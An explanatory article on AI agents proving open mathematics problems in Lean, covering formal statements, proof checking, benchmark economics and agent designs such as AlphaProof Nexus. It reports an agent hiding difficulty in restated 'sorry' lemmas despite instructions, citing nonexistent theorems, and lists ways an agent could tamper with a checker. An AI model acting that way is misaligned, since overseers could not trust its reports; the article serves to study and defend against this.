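# Can AI Agents Solve Open Problems in Pure Mathematics? Formal Statements as the Best Case for Agentic Work

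## What is an open problem, and what does a formal statement of one look like?

An open problem in mathematics is a precise question that nobody has published an answer to. For most of the subject's history, only mathematicians worked on such questions, and they judged each other's answers. Proof assistants and AI agents have changed this. A person or a program can write a mathematical claim and its proof as code, and a proof assistant checks every step. AI agents are language models that work through long tasks by themselves, using tools. An agent can therefore attempt an open problem and have a proof assistant check the attempt, with no human referee for the reasoning. Since May 2026, AI systems have resolved famous problems as well as neglected ones. People disagree about how far the exactness of mathematics explains those successes and what they imply for other kinds of work.

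### Theorems, conjectures and open problems

A proof is a chain of reasoning that starts from accepted assumptions and reaches a claim by steps that allow no exceptions. A claim with a proof is a theorem, and a claim that mathematicians believe but have not proved is a conjecture. A single exception, called a counterexample, disproves a claim about all numbers. For example, 9 disproves the claim that every odd number above 1 is prime. Proving or disproving a conjecture resolves it and closes the problem.

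One conjecture looks like school arithmetic. A unit fraction is 1 divided by a positive whole number, such as 1/2 or 1/7. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician famous for the problems he posed, and Ernst Straus conjectured that for every whole number n greater than 2, the fraction 4/n is a sum of three different unit fractions:

4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z, with x, y and z positive whole numbers and x < y < z.

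The conjecture first appeared in a 1950 paper by Erdős, according to the survey *Egyptian Fractions* (2022). For n = 5, Barbeau, in *The 4/N Problem*, gives 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/10. Over the common denominator 10 the right-hand side is 5/10 + 2/10 + 1/10, which makes 8/10, and that is 4/5. The condition that n exceeds 2 has a reason. Three different unit fractions add up to at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6, and 4/2 is already 2. (Many authors start at n = 2 and let fractions repeat, since 2 = 1 + 1/2 + 1/2. Above 2 the two versions are equivalent.)

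The solution for n = 5 belongs to a family. Whenever n leaves remainder 2 on division by 3,

4/n = 1/n + 1/((n+1)/3) + 1/(n(n+1)/3),

because the last two terms add up to 3/n. Put n = 5 and the denominators are 5, 2 and 10. Other formulas cover other remainders. If one sorts the whole numbers by their remainder on division by 840, such formulas settle all but six of the 840 classes, as Trybushnyi notes in *The exponent 3/4 for the exceptional sets…* (2026). It is also enough to treat prime n, since multiplying x, y and z by k turns a solution for n into one for kn.

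No one has proved the remaining cases. Weisstein's *Erdős-Straus Conjecture* traces computer searches from 10^14 in 1999 to 10^18 in 2025, none of which found an exception. A probabilistic argument in *Egyptian Fractions* suggests that at most finitely many exceptions exist. Trybushnyi proved in November 2026 that there are at most N·exp(−c(log N)^(3/4)) exceptions among the whole numbers up to N, where c is a fixed positive number. This improves on the exponent of 2/3 that R. C. Vaughan proved in 1970, and it means that the share of numbers up to N that are exceptions approaches zero as N grows. But the bound takes effect only for N above 2^(2^59), a number with more than 10^17 digits, and even there it allows exceptions. A single exception would make the conjecture false, so it remains open.

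The contributors to Formal Conjectures, a public collection of problems written as code, call a problem open when it has no solution "accepted by the community", according to Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures* page. Nobody certifies this status, so the label depends on what people know of the literature. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who curates Erdős's questions at erdosproblems.com, warns readers that the status of each open problem reflects his current belief and that a solution may exist in papers he has not seen. In *Formal Conjectures*, Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026) followed a fixed set of 100 statements that the project had labelled open, and three turned out to have answers already in print.

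*Open Erdös Problems Milestone* (Huschenbeth, 2026) points out that the Erdős database has separate labels for problems that a finite computation could prove ("verifiable") or disprove ("falsifiable"), though the website colours both as open. The Erdős–Straus conjecture is falsifiable in this sense. For any given n, the smallest denominator must lie between n/4 and 3n/4, which leaves finitely many combinations to try, so a computer could confirm a counterexample if someone found one. On 17 October 2026 the database held 1,221 problems, of which 576 were resolved and 645 were not, according to *Erdős problems in the AI era*.

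### Lean, its kernel and its library

Most of the work on AI and open problems uses the proof assistant Lean. Lean dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). It is neither an AI system nor a calculator like Mathematica, though people can build AI on top of it (Rothgang, *Introduction to Mathlib*, 2026). A user imports definitions and theorems from a library, writes a statement in Lean's language, and then writes a proof. Most users write proofs with tactics, which are small programs that fill in parts of the argument.

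Trust in a Lean proof depends mainly on the kernel, a small program that does the final checking. Tactics may have bugs, and the person or AI choosing them may make mistakes, but the kernel accepts the finished proof only if each step follows from the rules. It therefore hardly matters who or what wrote the proof. Other programmers have written independent kernels, which guard against a bug in the official one. Checking is also fast. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, the fastest checker went through Lean's entire mathematical library, 112 million lines in exported form, in 63 seconds.

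Every proof rests on axioms, assumptions that one accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other count as equal.
- `Classical.choice`: given a collection with at least one member, one may pick a member.
- `Quot.sound`: when one groups objects by a relation, related objects become the same object, much as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same number.

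Lean also has a placeholder for a missing proof, the word `sorry`. A user can state a theorem, write `sorry` in place of its proof, and then use the theorem as though it were proved. Lean treats the gap as an axiom, `sorryAx`, which makes gaps easy to find, even in other theorems that the proof relies on. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and a finished proof should show at most the three standard ones. For AI-written proofs that no one has reviewed, the manual recommends a stricter tool, comparator, which checks that the theorem matches a trusted copy of the statement and can run several kernels on the proof.

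Lean's shared library is Mathlib. In August 2026 Rothgang counted 770 contributors, 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in it, with many of the theorems and definitions generated automatically. Mathlib matters for open problems because it supplies definitions that formal statements need. A conjecture about prime numbers can't be stated in Lean until somebody has defined "prime", and in areas that Mathlib covers thinly, writing the definitions alone can be hard work.

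Mathematicians can consider a problem solved for years before it has a proof in Lean. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, and its statement in Lean is a single line, but the formalisation of the proof (its translation into Lean) was still under way in August 2026.

### The Erdős–Straus conjecture as code

A formal statement is a claim in a proof assistant's language. Up to small points of notation, Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 242* has the conjecture in this form:

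```lean
theorem erdos_242 (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n) :
    ∃ x y z : ℕ, 1 ≤ x ∧ x < y ∧ y < z ∧
      (4 : ℚ) / n = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z := by
  sorry
```

The first line names the claim after its number in Bloom's collection. `(n : ℕ)` introduces n as a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). `(hn : 2 < n)` is the assumption that n is greater than 2, labelled `hn` so that a proof can refer to it. Everything before the colon at the end of that line is given, and what follows, up to `:=`, must be proved. The symbol `∃` means "there exist", here three natural numbers x, y and z, and `∧` means "and". So x must be at least 1, y larger than x, z larger than y, and the equation must hold. `:=` separates the statement from its proof, `by` introduces a proof written with tactics, and `sorry` stands in for the missing proof.

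The least obvious symbol is `ℚ`, which denotes the rational numbers, or fractions. Writing `(4 : ℚ)` makes Lean divide exactly. Without it, Lean would divide natural numbers and round down, so 4/5 would equal 0 and the formal statement would have a trivial proof.

The case n = 5 needs no `sorry`:

```lean
example : ∃ x y z : ℕ, 1 ≤ x ∧ x < y ∧ y < z ∧
    (4 : ℚ) / 5 = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z :=
  ⟨2, 5, 10, by norm_num⟩
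```

The last line supplies the three numbers, and the tactic `norm_num` does the arithmetic from Barbeau's example. A proof of the full conjecture would have to show that such numbers exist for every n above 2. A disproof would have to give an n above 2 and show that no x, y and z work for it.

Some problems ask for a value instead of a proof. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem, for instance, is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Firsching and colleagues write such questions with two gaps, one for the answer and one for the proof that it is correct. A human still has to judge the answer, because a program asked which numbers have some property could answer "the numbers with that property", and the kernel would accept the proof.

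Lean can verify that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement the mathematician had in mind. Trybushnyi's paper is a good example of how to deal with this. He wrote the proof of his new bound in Lean as well as in prose, and restated the main theorems in a short separate file that uses only Mathlib's definitions. A reader can compare that file with the paper, while Lean's kernel checks the thousands of intermediate steps.

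### Models, agents and budgets

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including code and mathematical arguments. On its own, it gives one answer and stops. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It writes a proof, runs Lean, reads the error messages and tries again, without a person directing each step. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, the instructions and some memory of earlier attempts. The run ends when it reaches its budget, which is a limit on time, money or attempts.

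AlphaProof Nexus, from Google DeepMind, is one such system. Its harness runs Gemini 3.1 Pro in a loop with Lean's feedback, selects among proof sketches during the run, and hands smaller steps to AlphaProof, a separate program that searches for formal proofs. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) covers several others, including AxiomProver, Aristotle and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent. A model's success rate means little without its harness and budget. On a set of 100 statements with known proofs, Firsching and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 proved about 39% in single answers and 68% with Lean's tools. They put the cost of agents that work over many turns at up to $100 per problem.

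### A public stock of formal problems

Formal Conjectures is the main public source of open problems in Lean. Google DeepMind hosts it, and anyone may read it or add to it. Its size changes quickly, so any total needs a date. In the version of their paper from 12 November 2026, Firsching and colleagues count 7,559 statements:

| Source | Open | Solved | Supporting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems | 827 | 1,943 | 654 | 3,424 |
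| Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences | 190 | 155 | 1,455 | 1,800 |
| Wikipedia | 286 | 277 | 316 | 879 |
| Ben Green's list of open problems | 98 | 146 | 40 | 284 |
| All others | 241 | 402 | 529 | 1,172 |
| Total | 1,642 | 2,923 | 2,994 | 7,559 |

These are counts of statements, and one problem often yields several, such as a special case or a stronger variant, so the collection can hold 827 open statements from a list with 645 unresolved problems. "Solved" means that experts accept a solution, and only 42% of the solved statements have a known formal proof. Most of the supporting statements are tests, small facts that should hold if a new definition is right, and contributors have proved nearly all of these.

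The collection has 4,689 statements in number theory and 2,372 in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, but only 180 in algebraic geometry. (A statement may belong to more than one field.) Firsching and colleagues attribute this bias partly to the appeal of famous conjectures and Erdős problems, and partly to the limits of what Mathlib can express. A success rate on this collection therefore mostly reflects performance in number theory and combinatorics.

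Volunteers write many of the statements alongside DeepMind's researchers. Firsching (2025) counted 43 community contributors, some of them new to Lean. According to Google DeepMind's *Ways to contribute*, a newcomer announces the planned addition on GitHub, writes the statement in a file that cites its source, tags it by status and field, and submits it for others to review. Six Lean specialists, including Kevin Buzzard and Johan Commelin, audited the project's set-up and first batch of problems before the public release.

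Readers report errors in the formal statements on GitHub or submit corrections themselves. AI systems also help find errors, since a surprisingly easy proof or disproof often means that the code does not match the problem. The maintainers check any result on an open conjecture by hand. Sometimes the error is in the source. Bloom has regularly clarified the wording of problems on his site when such errors are found, and AlphaProof used the pair 10003 and 10005 to refute a remark attached to Erdős problem 730.

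The corrections also make AI systems harder to compare, because a repaired statement is a different test. The maintainers therefore publish frozen versions at intervals and put each correction into the next one.

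## Why are formal statements thought to give AI agents their best conditions?

Once someone has written an open problem in Lean, an agent can search for a proof with little human help. The goal is exact, a program checks every attempt, and the agent needs no equipment beyond a computer. Developers can also train models on the results of these checks. For these reasons, several researchers have argued that mathematics suits AI unusually well. Their argument is mostly about checking, though, and gives much less reason to expect that an agent will find a proof.

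### An exact goal

A Lean statement fixes what counts as success before anyone starts work. In *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024) compared this with chess and Go, where the rules determine which moves are legal and AI has done very well. They conceded that mathematics, with infinitely many positions and moves, could be much harder than Go.

Ordinary mathematical prose often leaves out conditions that experts tend to supply without noticing. Erdős problem 978 asks whether, for a polynomial f of degree k, infinitely many of the values f(n) are (k−2)-power-free, meaning that no prime raised to the power k−2 divides them. Firsching and colleagues report that it took several attempts to write this in Lean, and that the attempts exposed missing conditions. If k = 3, the question asks for values that no prime divides at all, and there are only finitely many of those,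 so k has to exceed 3. For some polynomials, a single prime power p^(k−2) divides every value, so the answer is trivially no. The repaired question excludes both cases, along with every k that is a power of two.

Famous problems have an advantage here, because generations of mathematicians have restated them and worked through special cases. For example, a Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians conjecture that one with 4k rows exists for every positive whole number k. Firsching and colleagues suggest stating the general conjecture in Lean alongside the solved cases, which run up to k = 166, and the first open case, k = 167. The solved cases test the definition, and k = 167 gives an agent a smaller target than the full conjecture.

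Many of the problems used to test AI have had no such attention. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, tested language models on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. For 47% of them, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence listed no links or references. Nobody has spent decades going over these questions, so this part of the argument applies much less to open problems in general than to well-known ones.

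An agent also gets full credit for either proving or disproving a conjecture. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in AlphaProof Nexus. The Lean file states that the conjecture is equivalent to a truth value, which the agent may set to `True` or `False`. Proving the equivalence proves the conjecture if the agent chose `True` and disproves it if the agent chose `False`. A false conjecture is therefore as good a target as a true one, and nobody needs to know in advance whether a conjecture is true.

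Formal statements have two drawbacks. A conjecture may be independent of Lean's axioms, as Adamczewski notes, in which case neither it nor its negation can be proved from them. The format also gives no credit for partial results. Suppose an agent showed that some obscure conjecture implies the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about a simple rule for generating whole numbers. Mathematicians would often accept that as a final answer on the obscure conjecture, but the benchmark would record a failure.

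### A cheap check that is hard to fool

Language models can write convincing proofs that are wrong. In his talk slides *Where is mathematics going?*, Kevin Buzzard, one of the Lean specialists who audited Formal Conjectures, writes that a language model can easily prove Pythagoras' theorem but makes logical errors or leaves gaps elsewhere. Proof assistants, he adds, have "superhuman accuracy" but need somebody else to supply the ideas. He calls combining the two a "no-brainer" and compares it with giving a model Python so that it can multiply ten-digit numbers.

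Tsoukalas and colleagues argue that formal statements save expert labour. One subtle mistake in an unreviewed step can invalidate everything after it, which limits the length of tasks an AI can be given, and expert review takes a lot of labour. If every proof has to pass Lean first, experts only need to review the ones that do.

Checking a formal proof takes little time compared with searching for one. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public service where anyone can submit Lean statements for a language model to prove. The model's text generation takes 86% of the running time, and Lean's checking takes 9%.

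Formal proof checking is also hard to cheat. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a benchmark of 68 difficult Erdős problems, uses checks designed for an agent that tries to. The agent works in a sealed container, and only the source code it writes leaves. A second container compiles the code and passes it to Comparator, the tool that Lean's manual recommends for AI-written proofs. An agent could tamper with its own copy of Mathlib, but that copy never reaches the checker. It could also redefine a term in the conjecture, add an axiom or switch off the kernel, but Comparator rejects altered definitions and extra axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. Readers still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and its sandbox.

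In one comparison, two such checkers largely agreed. Adamczewski's main results relied on an older checker, SafeVerify, which accepted Claude Opus 4.8's answers to 147 of the 492 conjectures. Comparator accepted 144. It rejected the answers to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs on which SafeVerify had run out of resources. None of these differences involved a checker accepting bad reasoning.

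### No laboratory, and endless practice

An agent also needs little from outside the sealed container, which has Lean, Mathlib, a computer algebra system and Python but no network connection. It doesn't have to wait for an experiment or guess what a client wants. Adamczewski also gave some agents 476,000 mathematics papers, but on a random subset of 100 conjectures they did no better than agents without the papers. This may not hold for problems that depend on a deep theorem, because the conjectures mostly concern elementary operations on whole numbers.

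Each attempt to prove a formal statement needs so little that a model can make many. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), argues that AI can practise a task if the environment is resettable, efficient and rewardable, meaning that one can start again, make many attempts and have each one scored automatically. A Lean statement meets all three conditions.

The scoring matters because of reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model makes attempts and receives a reward for the good ones, and the training process makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists five properties that make it so:

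- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- one can check many solutions at once;
- the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely;
- one can rank solutions by how good they are.

Formal proofs do well on the first four, although a long proof can take more than seconds to check. They fail the last because the kernel either accepts a proof or does not. Wei suggests averaging pass/fail results over many examples. That works for training on a large set of problems, some of which the model can already solve, but not for a single open problem on which every attempt fails, since the average is then zero. AlphaProof Nexus gets around this by having a cheaper model rank unfinished proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The ranking guides the search, but it is a language model's opinion and, unlike the kernel's check, cannot establish that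 a proof is correct.

Models learn from worked examples, and research mathematics has few of them. Yang and colleagues wanted verified feedback as a training signal because it could make up for this shortage. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, where they trained AlphaProof by reinforcement learning in Lean.

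Later results suggest that an agent can benefit from Lean without such a specialised prover. When Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof by itself on nine Erdős problems, it solved none, while a general language model in a simple loop with Lean solved all nine. Eureka, which uses a model with no task-specific training, proves 670 of the 672 university competition problems in PutnamBench. Lean's error messages clearly help during the attempt, whatever part Lean played in training.

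### Software, laboratories and prose

Software is the nearest comparison, since programmers already run automatic tests on AI-written code. But tests cover only some of the possible inputs. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues calculate that a program that fails on a share ε of inputs passes all k tests drawn at random with probability (1−ε)^k. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 therefore passes 1,000 such tests about 90% of the time.

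Hand-picked tests do better than random ones, but they catch only the failures that somebody thought of. A bug survived for nearly a decade in Java's standard binary search, which looks for an item in a sorted list, because no test used a long enough list. To find the middle of the list, the search added two positions and halved the sum, but on very long lists the sum was too large for the computer's number format.

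Training makes the problem worse. Every correct program passes the tests, but so do wrong programs whose errors the tests miss. A model rewarded only for passing the tests may learn to write either kind.

A programmer can write a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, and prove that the code satisfies it for every input. Amrollahi and colleagues found that models were poor at such proofs. For 60% of its programs on Verina, a set of 189 small tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 passed the tests but could not prove the code right or wrong in up to 50 attempts each way. Newer systems do far better, and *Eureka* reports success on 850 of 866 program-verification tasks. Software with a specification can therefore offer much the same conditions as mathematics, but most everyday software has no specification.

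In empirical science, checking an idea is often the slow part. Wei's example is a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose but years to test on a population, and the result would be noisy because people's lives differ in many other ways. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised a related doubt in August 2026, after OpenAI announced ten new mathematical results. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, he praised the model but warned that mathematics offers right-or-wrong feedback and endless artificial practice problems, while cancer research and military strategy do not. He therefore sees success in mathematics as weak evidence about other fields.

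Prose proofs fall in between, because they need no laboratory but people have to read them. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the second round of First Proof, a test of AI on research problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. Thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees on each. They could ask for revisions to flawed proofs and comment on novelty, which Lean can't do. But referees have to repeat all that work for every new AI system.

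### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose an agent has a chance p of proving a statement in one attempt, and that its attempts are independent. All N attempts fail with probability (1−p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1−p)^N.

If each attempt independently has a 3% chance of producing a proof, ten attempts give a 26% chance of at least one. It takes 23 attempts to pass 50%, and 100 give about 95%.

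If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an agent that continues until it succeeds will spend c/p on average. The first attempt costs c, and with probability 1−p the agent fails and starts again, so the expected total C satisfies C = c + (1−p)C, which gives C = c/p. FrontierMath Erdős allows $300 per problem. If each attempt costs that much and p = 0.03, a proof costs $10,000 on average.

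All this assumes that somebody can recognise the successful attempt. Suppose that a verifier accepts every correct proof but also accepts a share f of the bad ones. Of 1,000 attempts at p = 0.03, 30 are correct and 970 are bad. If f is 0.05, the verifier accepts about 48 of the bad ones, so only 30 of roughly 78 accepted proofs are correct, or 38%. In general the correct share is

p / (p + f(1−p)),

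and if f is zero, it is 100%.

More attempts don't repair this. An agent that stops at the first accepted proof will be right 38% of the time, however large its budget. And the problem grows as p shrinks:

| Chance per attempt, p | Attempts for an even chance | Expected cost at $300 each | Correct share of accepted proofs, f = 5% | Highest f that keeps 99% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 | $1,000 | 90% | 1 in 230 |
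| 3% | 23 | $10,000 | 38% | 1 in 3,200 |
| 0.3% | 231 | $100,000 | 6% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 0.03% | 2,311 | $1 million | 0.6% | 1 in 330,000 |

Harder problems need more reliable verifiers, and it is hard to imagine a human referee who wrongly passes only one bad proof in 330,000. This is the strongest reason to use a proof assistant for open problems in particular. Lean's false acceptance rate is presumably not zero either. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledges that Lean surely has bugs, but expects false acceptances to be exceedingly rare.

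If the chance of success differs between problems, applying the formula to an average rate overstates the benefit of retries. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives a small example. On 48 very hard problems with known answers, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 6 in each of two runs. If each problem had the same one-in-eight chance, two runs would solve about 11 different problems on average. They solved 8, because the second run solved 4 of the same problems as the first.

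The differences can be much greater on open problems. On the FrontierMath Erdős set, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, while none of its 172 attempts on 63 other problems succeeded. The formula hardly matters for the first problem, but for the others nobody knows whether p is one in a hundred or one in a billion, and finding out would cost roughly c/p.

A wide spread of difficulty would also explain why, in Adamczewski's results, the share of conjectures resolved rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. If some problems need ten attempts, others a hundred and others a thousand, each tenfold increase resolves the next group.

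### Cheap checking and hard finding

Nothing in the argument implies that p is large. In principle, a computer could list every possible proof and check each one, but if a proof takes 50 steps and each step has ten plausible continuations, there are 10^50 candidates. A machine that checked a billion of them per second would need more than 10^33 years. Success therefore depends almost entirely on how well the model guesses, and a faster kernel would hardly help. On a smaller scale, Eureka's figures show that its runs would be only about a tenth shorter if Lean's checking took no time.

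Tsoukalas and colleagues examined their agent's failed attempts. It often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the original claim in slightly different words, then put `sorry` in place of the lemma's proof. Telling the agent not to do this did not stop it. In other cases it relied on supposedly established theorems that did not exist. Lean flagged every gap, so nobody mistook these files for proofs, but locating a gap does not provide an idea for closing it.

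The chance p that an attempt succeeds depends on the model, the harness and the date as well as the problem, so a low p can rise. Epoch AI (2026) lists 17 of the 68 FrontierMath Erdős problems as solved since the benchmark began, some perhaps without AI. Easy checking helps here too, because one can run every new model on the same statements without taking up referees' time.

### Problems whose answer is an object

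Some problems don't need a formal proof because their answer is a concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but easy for an ordinary program to check. Benchmark designers call this difference a generator–verifier gap. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* project launched a set of open problems chosen for this gap. One is to find a polynomial of degree 23 with whole-number coefficients whose Galois group is M23. The Galois group describes the symmetries among a polynomial's roots, and M23 is a particular group of 10,200,960 symmetries. A computer can quickly check whether a given polynomial qualifies, but no known technique, including large-scale search, has produced one.

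Epoch AI gave three reasons for avoiding Lean. Many fields did not yet have their basic definitions in Lean. Even if a problem could be written in Lean, its solution might need concepts that nobody had formalised. Lean had also been used less heavily than other programming tools, so models might find obscure bugs to exploit.

Bloom, who helped choose the problems, added in Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary* that in many areas, formalising an argument is much harder than finding one that seems to work. He wanted to see what AI could do when free to explore, and a checkable object allows this because it doesn't matter how the model found it.

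Some of these problems also provide the graded feedback that Lean lacks. Wei gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1. Every valid arrangement gets a score, which gets better as the outer hexagon shrinks, so a program such as Google's AlphaEvolve can improve its answer little by little.

The format allows only a narrow range of questions. Dan Romik, a mathematician on the same editorial board, observed that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would fit it and a proof would not. A disproof could consist of a counterexample, which is an object, but a proof must establish the general claim that no counterexample exists. This restriction is Adamczewski's main objection, since most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement.

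The check is also weaker for at least some of the problems. Where a problem asks for a construction that works for every whole number, Epoch AI asks for an algorithm and tests it on selected large numbers. Success is strong evidence, but the algorithm could still fail on numbers that were not tested. Each problem also needs its own checking program. Epoch AI (2026) removed two problems in July because, according to Adamczewski, their programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. Finally, Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of its problems have no solution of the required form, whereas in Lean an agent could try to prove that none exists.

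Later in 2026 Epoch AI also adopted Lean, first for OEIS Open in August and then for FrontierMath Erdős, for which Bloom chose the problems. He had said he hoped for a curated benchmark of formal conjectures, and regarded the two formats as complementary. His worry about how much work formalisation takes was justified. An OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, with an 18-page prose proof. The later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof used a deep theorem that the prose version could cite but that was not yet in Lean's library.

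## How does an agent search for a proof?

Most current agents search for a proof in a simple loop. A language model writes a proof in Lean, Lean quickly checks it, and the model repairs whatever fails. More elaborate designs let many copies of the model share unfinished work, or divide a theorem into lemmas, smaller claims that together prove it. These additions help on some problems, but the strength of the model seems to matter more.

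### Write, compile, repair

The basic agent in Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus is a good example of the plain loop. Tsoukalas and colleagues start it on a Lean file that contains a theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. Markers in the file show which parts the agent may edit, so it can add lemmas and proof steps but can't alter the theorem itself. The agent then works as follows:

1. The model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasons about the problem in ordinary language.
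2. It replaces a passage of the file with new Lean code, often leaving `sorry` in steps that it has yet to work out.
3. Lean compiles the file and returns any error messages.
4. The model reads the errors and edits the file again, until it ends the session.
5. A checking program confirms that the theorem is unchanged and that the agent has not added an axiom. If the file still contains `sorry`, the model adds a comment on what it has learned, and a new session starts from that file. If the file fails the check, the new session starts from the previous version.

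Only the file passes from one session to the next, so the comments and the unfinished code are the agent's whole memory.

The Erdős–Straus equation for n = 5 gives a small example of a repair. Suppose the model proposes the denominators 2, 5 and 20. Their unit fractions add up to 3/4 instead of 4/5, so the tactic `norm_num` fails, and Lean reports the line where it failed. The model can change 20 to 10 and compile again. In a longer file, one broken definition causes further errors wherever the file uses it, so it makes sense to repair the first error before looking at the others.

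Nexus runs many copies of this loop in parallel. They all start from the same file and share nothing. When one finds a proof, the others stop. The copies take different routes only because a language model's output is partly random.

Lean's error messages can make a large difference. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world's leading contest for school students. The model solved 6 problems when it had to write each proof in one go, even with 128 tries per problem. It solved 11 when it made a single first attempt and then had up to 20 rounds to correct it using Lean's error messages. Goedel-Prover-V2, a smaller model specialised in Lean proofs, did not benefit from the correction rounds (it solved 3 problems without them and 2 with them).

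Kung and colleagues also gave Gemini a correct prose proof of each problem and asked it just to translate the proof into Lean. It still solved only 6 in a single attempt. So the obstacle on these problems was writing long Lean code without mistakes, which error messages help with. Open problems are different because nobody has a proof to translate.

The loop doesn't need a proprietary model either. *Eureka* gets its near-perfect results on university competition problems with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose weights are openly available.

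### AlphaProof and tree search

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind built before general language models could use Lean well, works one tactic at a time. An unfinished Lean proof has a list of goals, the claims still to be proved, and each tactic changes that list. For example, one tactic replaces the goal "P and Q" with two goals, P and Q. A proof is a sequence of tactics that leaves no goals. The possible sequences form a tree, with the theorem at the root and a branch for each tactic one might try next.

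The tree is far too large to search completely. AlphaProof therefore uses a neural network that suggests tactics and estimates how promising the resulting goals are. The program tries the suggestions in Lean, drops those that produce errors, and spends more time on the branches that look best. Google DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero played chess and Go in much the same way, with moves in place of tactics.

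Hubert and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning. They used an AI system to translate a large set of problems into Lean, and AlphaProof attempted millions of them, with rewards based on Lean's checks of its proofs. For especially hard problems, AlphaProof can also continue training during the attempt by generating variants of the problem, trying to solve them, and learning from its successes.

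AlphaProof performed at the level of a silver medalist at the 2024 IMO, according to Nature Asia (2025). A separate program solved the geometry problem. The computation took days, while human contestants have nine hours.

AlphaProof is much weaker at research problems, which usually need a plan before any single step makes sense. It solved none of nine Erdős problems that a general model solved in the plain loop. Tsoukalas and colleagues gave it about 64 hours per problem on one of Google's AI chips, but they left out the extra training on variants, so it was not running at full strength.

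### AlphaProof Nexus

The full version of Nexus combines the two approaches. A general model plans the argument, and AlphaProof fills in small gaps. The system also keeps a shared population of proof sketches, which are Lean files that compile but may still contain `sorry`.

Ten copies of the model, called prover subagents, work on this population at the same time. Each subagent first takes one sketch to extend and two others for inspiration. Its prompt includes the sketch it will extend, that sketch's prose plan, and AlphaProof's results on earlier gaps. The system sometimes adds a random instruction, such as to combine earlier ideas or to try something completely new, so that the subagents don't all do the same thing.

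The subagent then makes up to 90 edits to the sketch and five calls to AlphaProof per session. For each gap, AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. A proof goes straight into the sketch. A disproof shows that the plan relies on a false lemma. AlphaProof usually gets only 400 search steps per gap, to limit the time spent on hopeless ones, and the system stores the results so that no gap has to be settled twice.

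Gemini 3.0 Flash, the cheaper model, ranks the unfinished sketches, reading seven at a time. Its instructions are to treat a `sorry` as an acceptable gap when it replaces a routine technical step, but not when it replaces the main idea. A sketch with acceptable gaps should rank above one with no gaps that follows a dead-end strategy.

A statistical model turns these rankings into ratings like those of chess players. It estimates a strength λ for each sketch and computes

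Elo = 1200 + 400 · log₁₀ λ.

A sketch rated 400 points above another is therefore ten times as strong, and under the model it should win ten out of eleven comparisons on average.

If the subagents always extended the top-rated sketch, they could all end up in the same dead end. Nexus keeps the 64 highest-rated sketches and scores each by

q + 0.2 · √V / (v + 1),

where q is the sketch's rating rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, v is the number of times subagents have already drawn that sketch, and V is the total number of draws across all 64. The second term favours sketches that have had little attention.

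Suppose V is 100. A top-rated sketch (q = 1) with 19 earlier draws scores 1 + 2/20 = 1.1. A sketch in the middle of the scale (q = 0.5) with one earlier draw scores 0.5 + 2/2 = 1.5, so it ranks higher. If its rating doesn't improve after two more sessions, its score falls to about 1.0, and the top-rated sketch ranks higher again.

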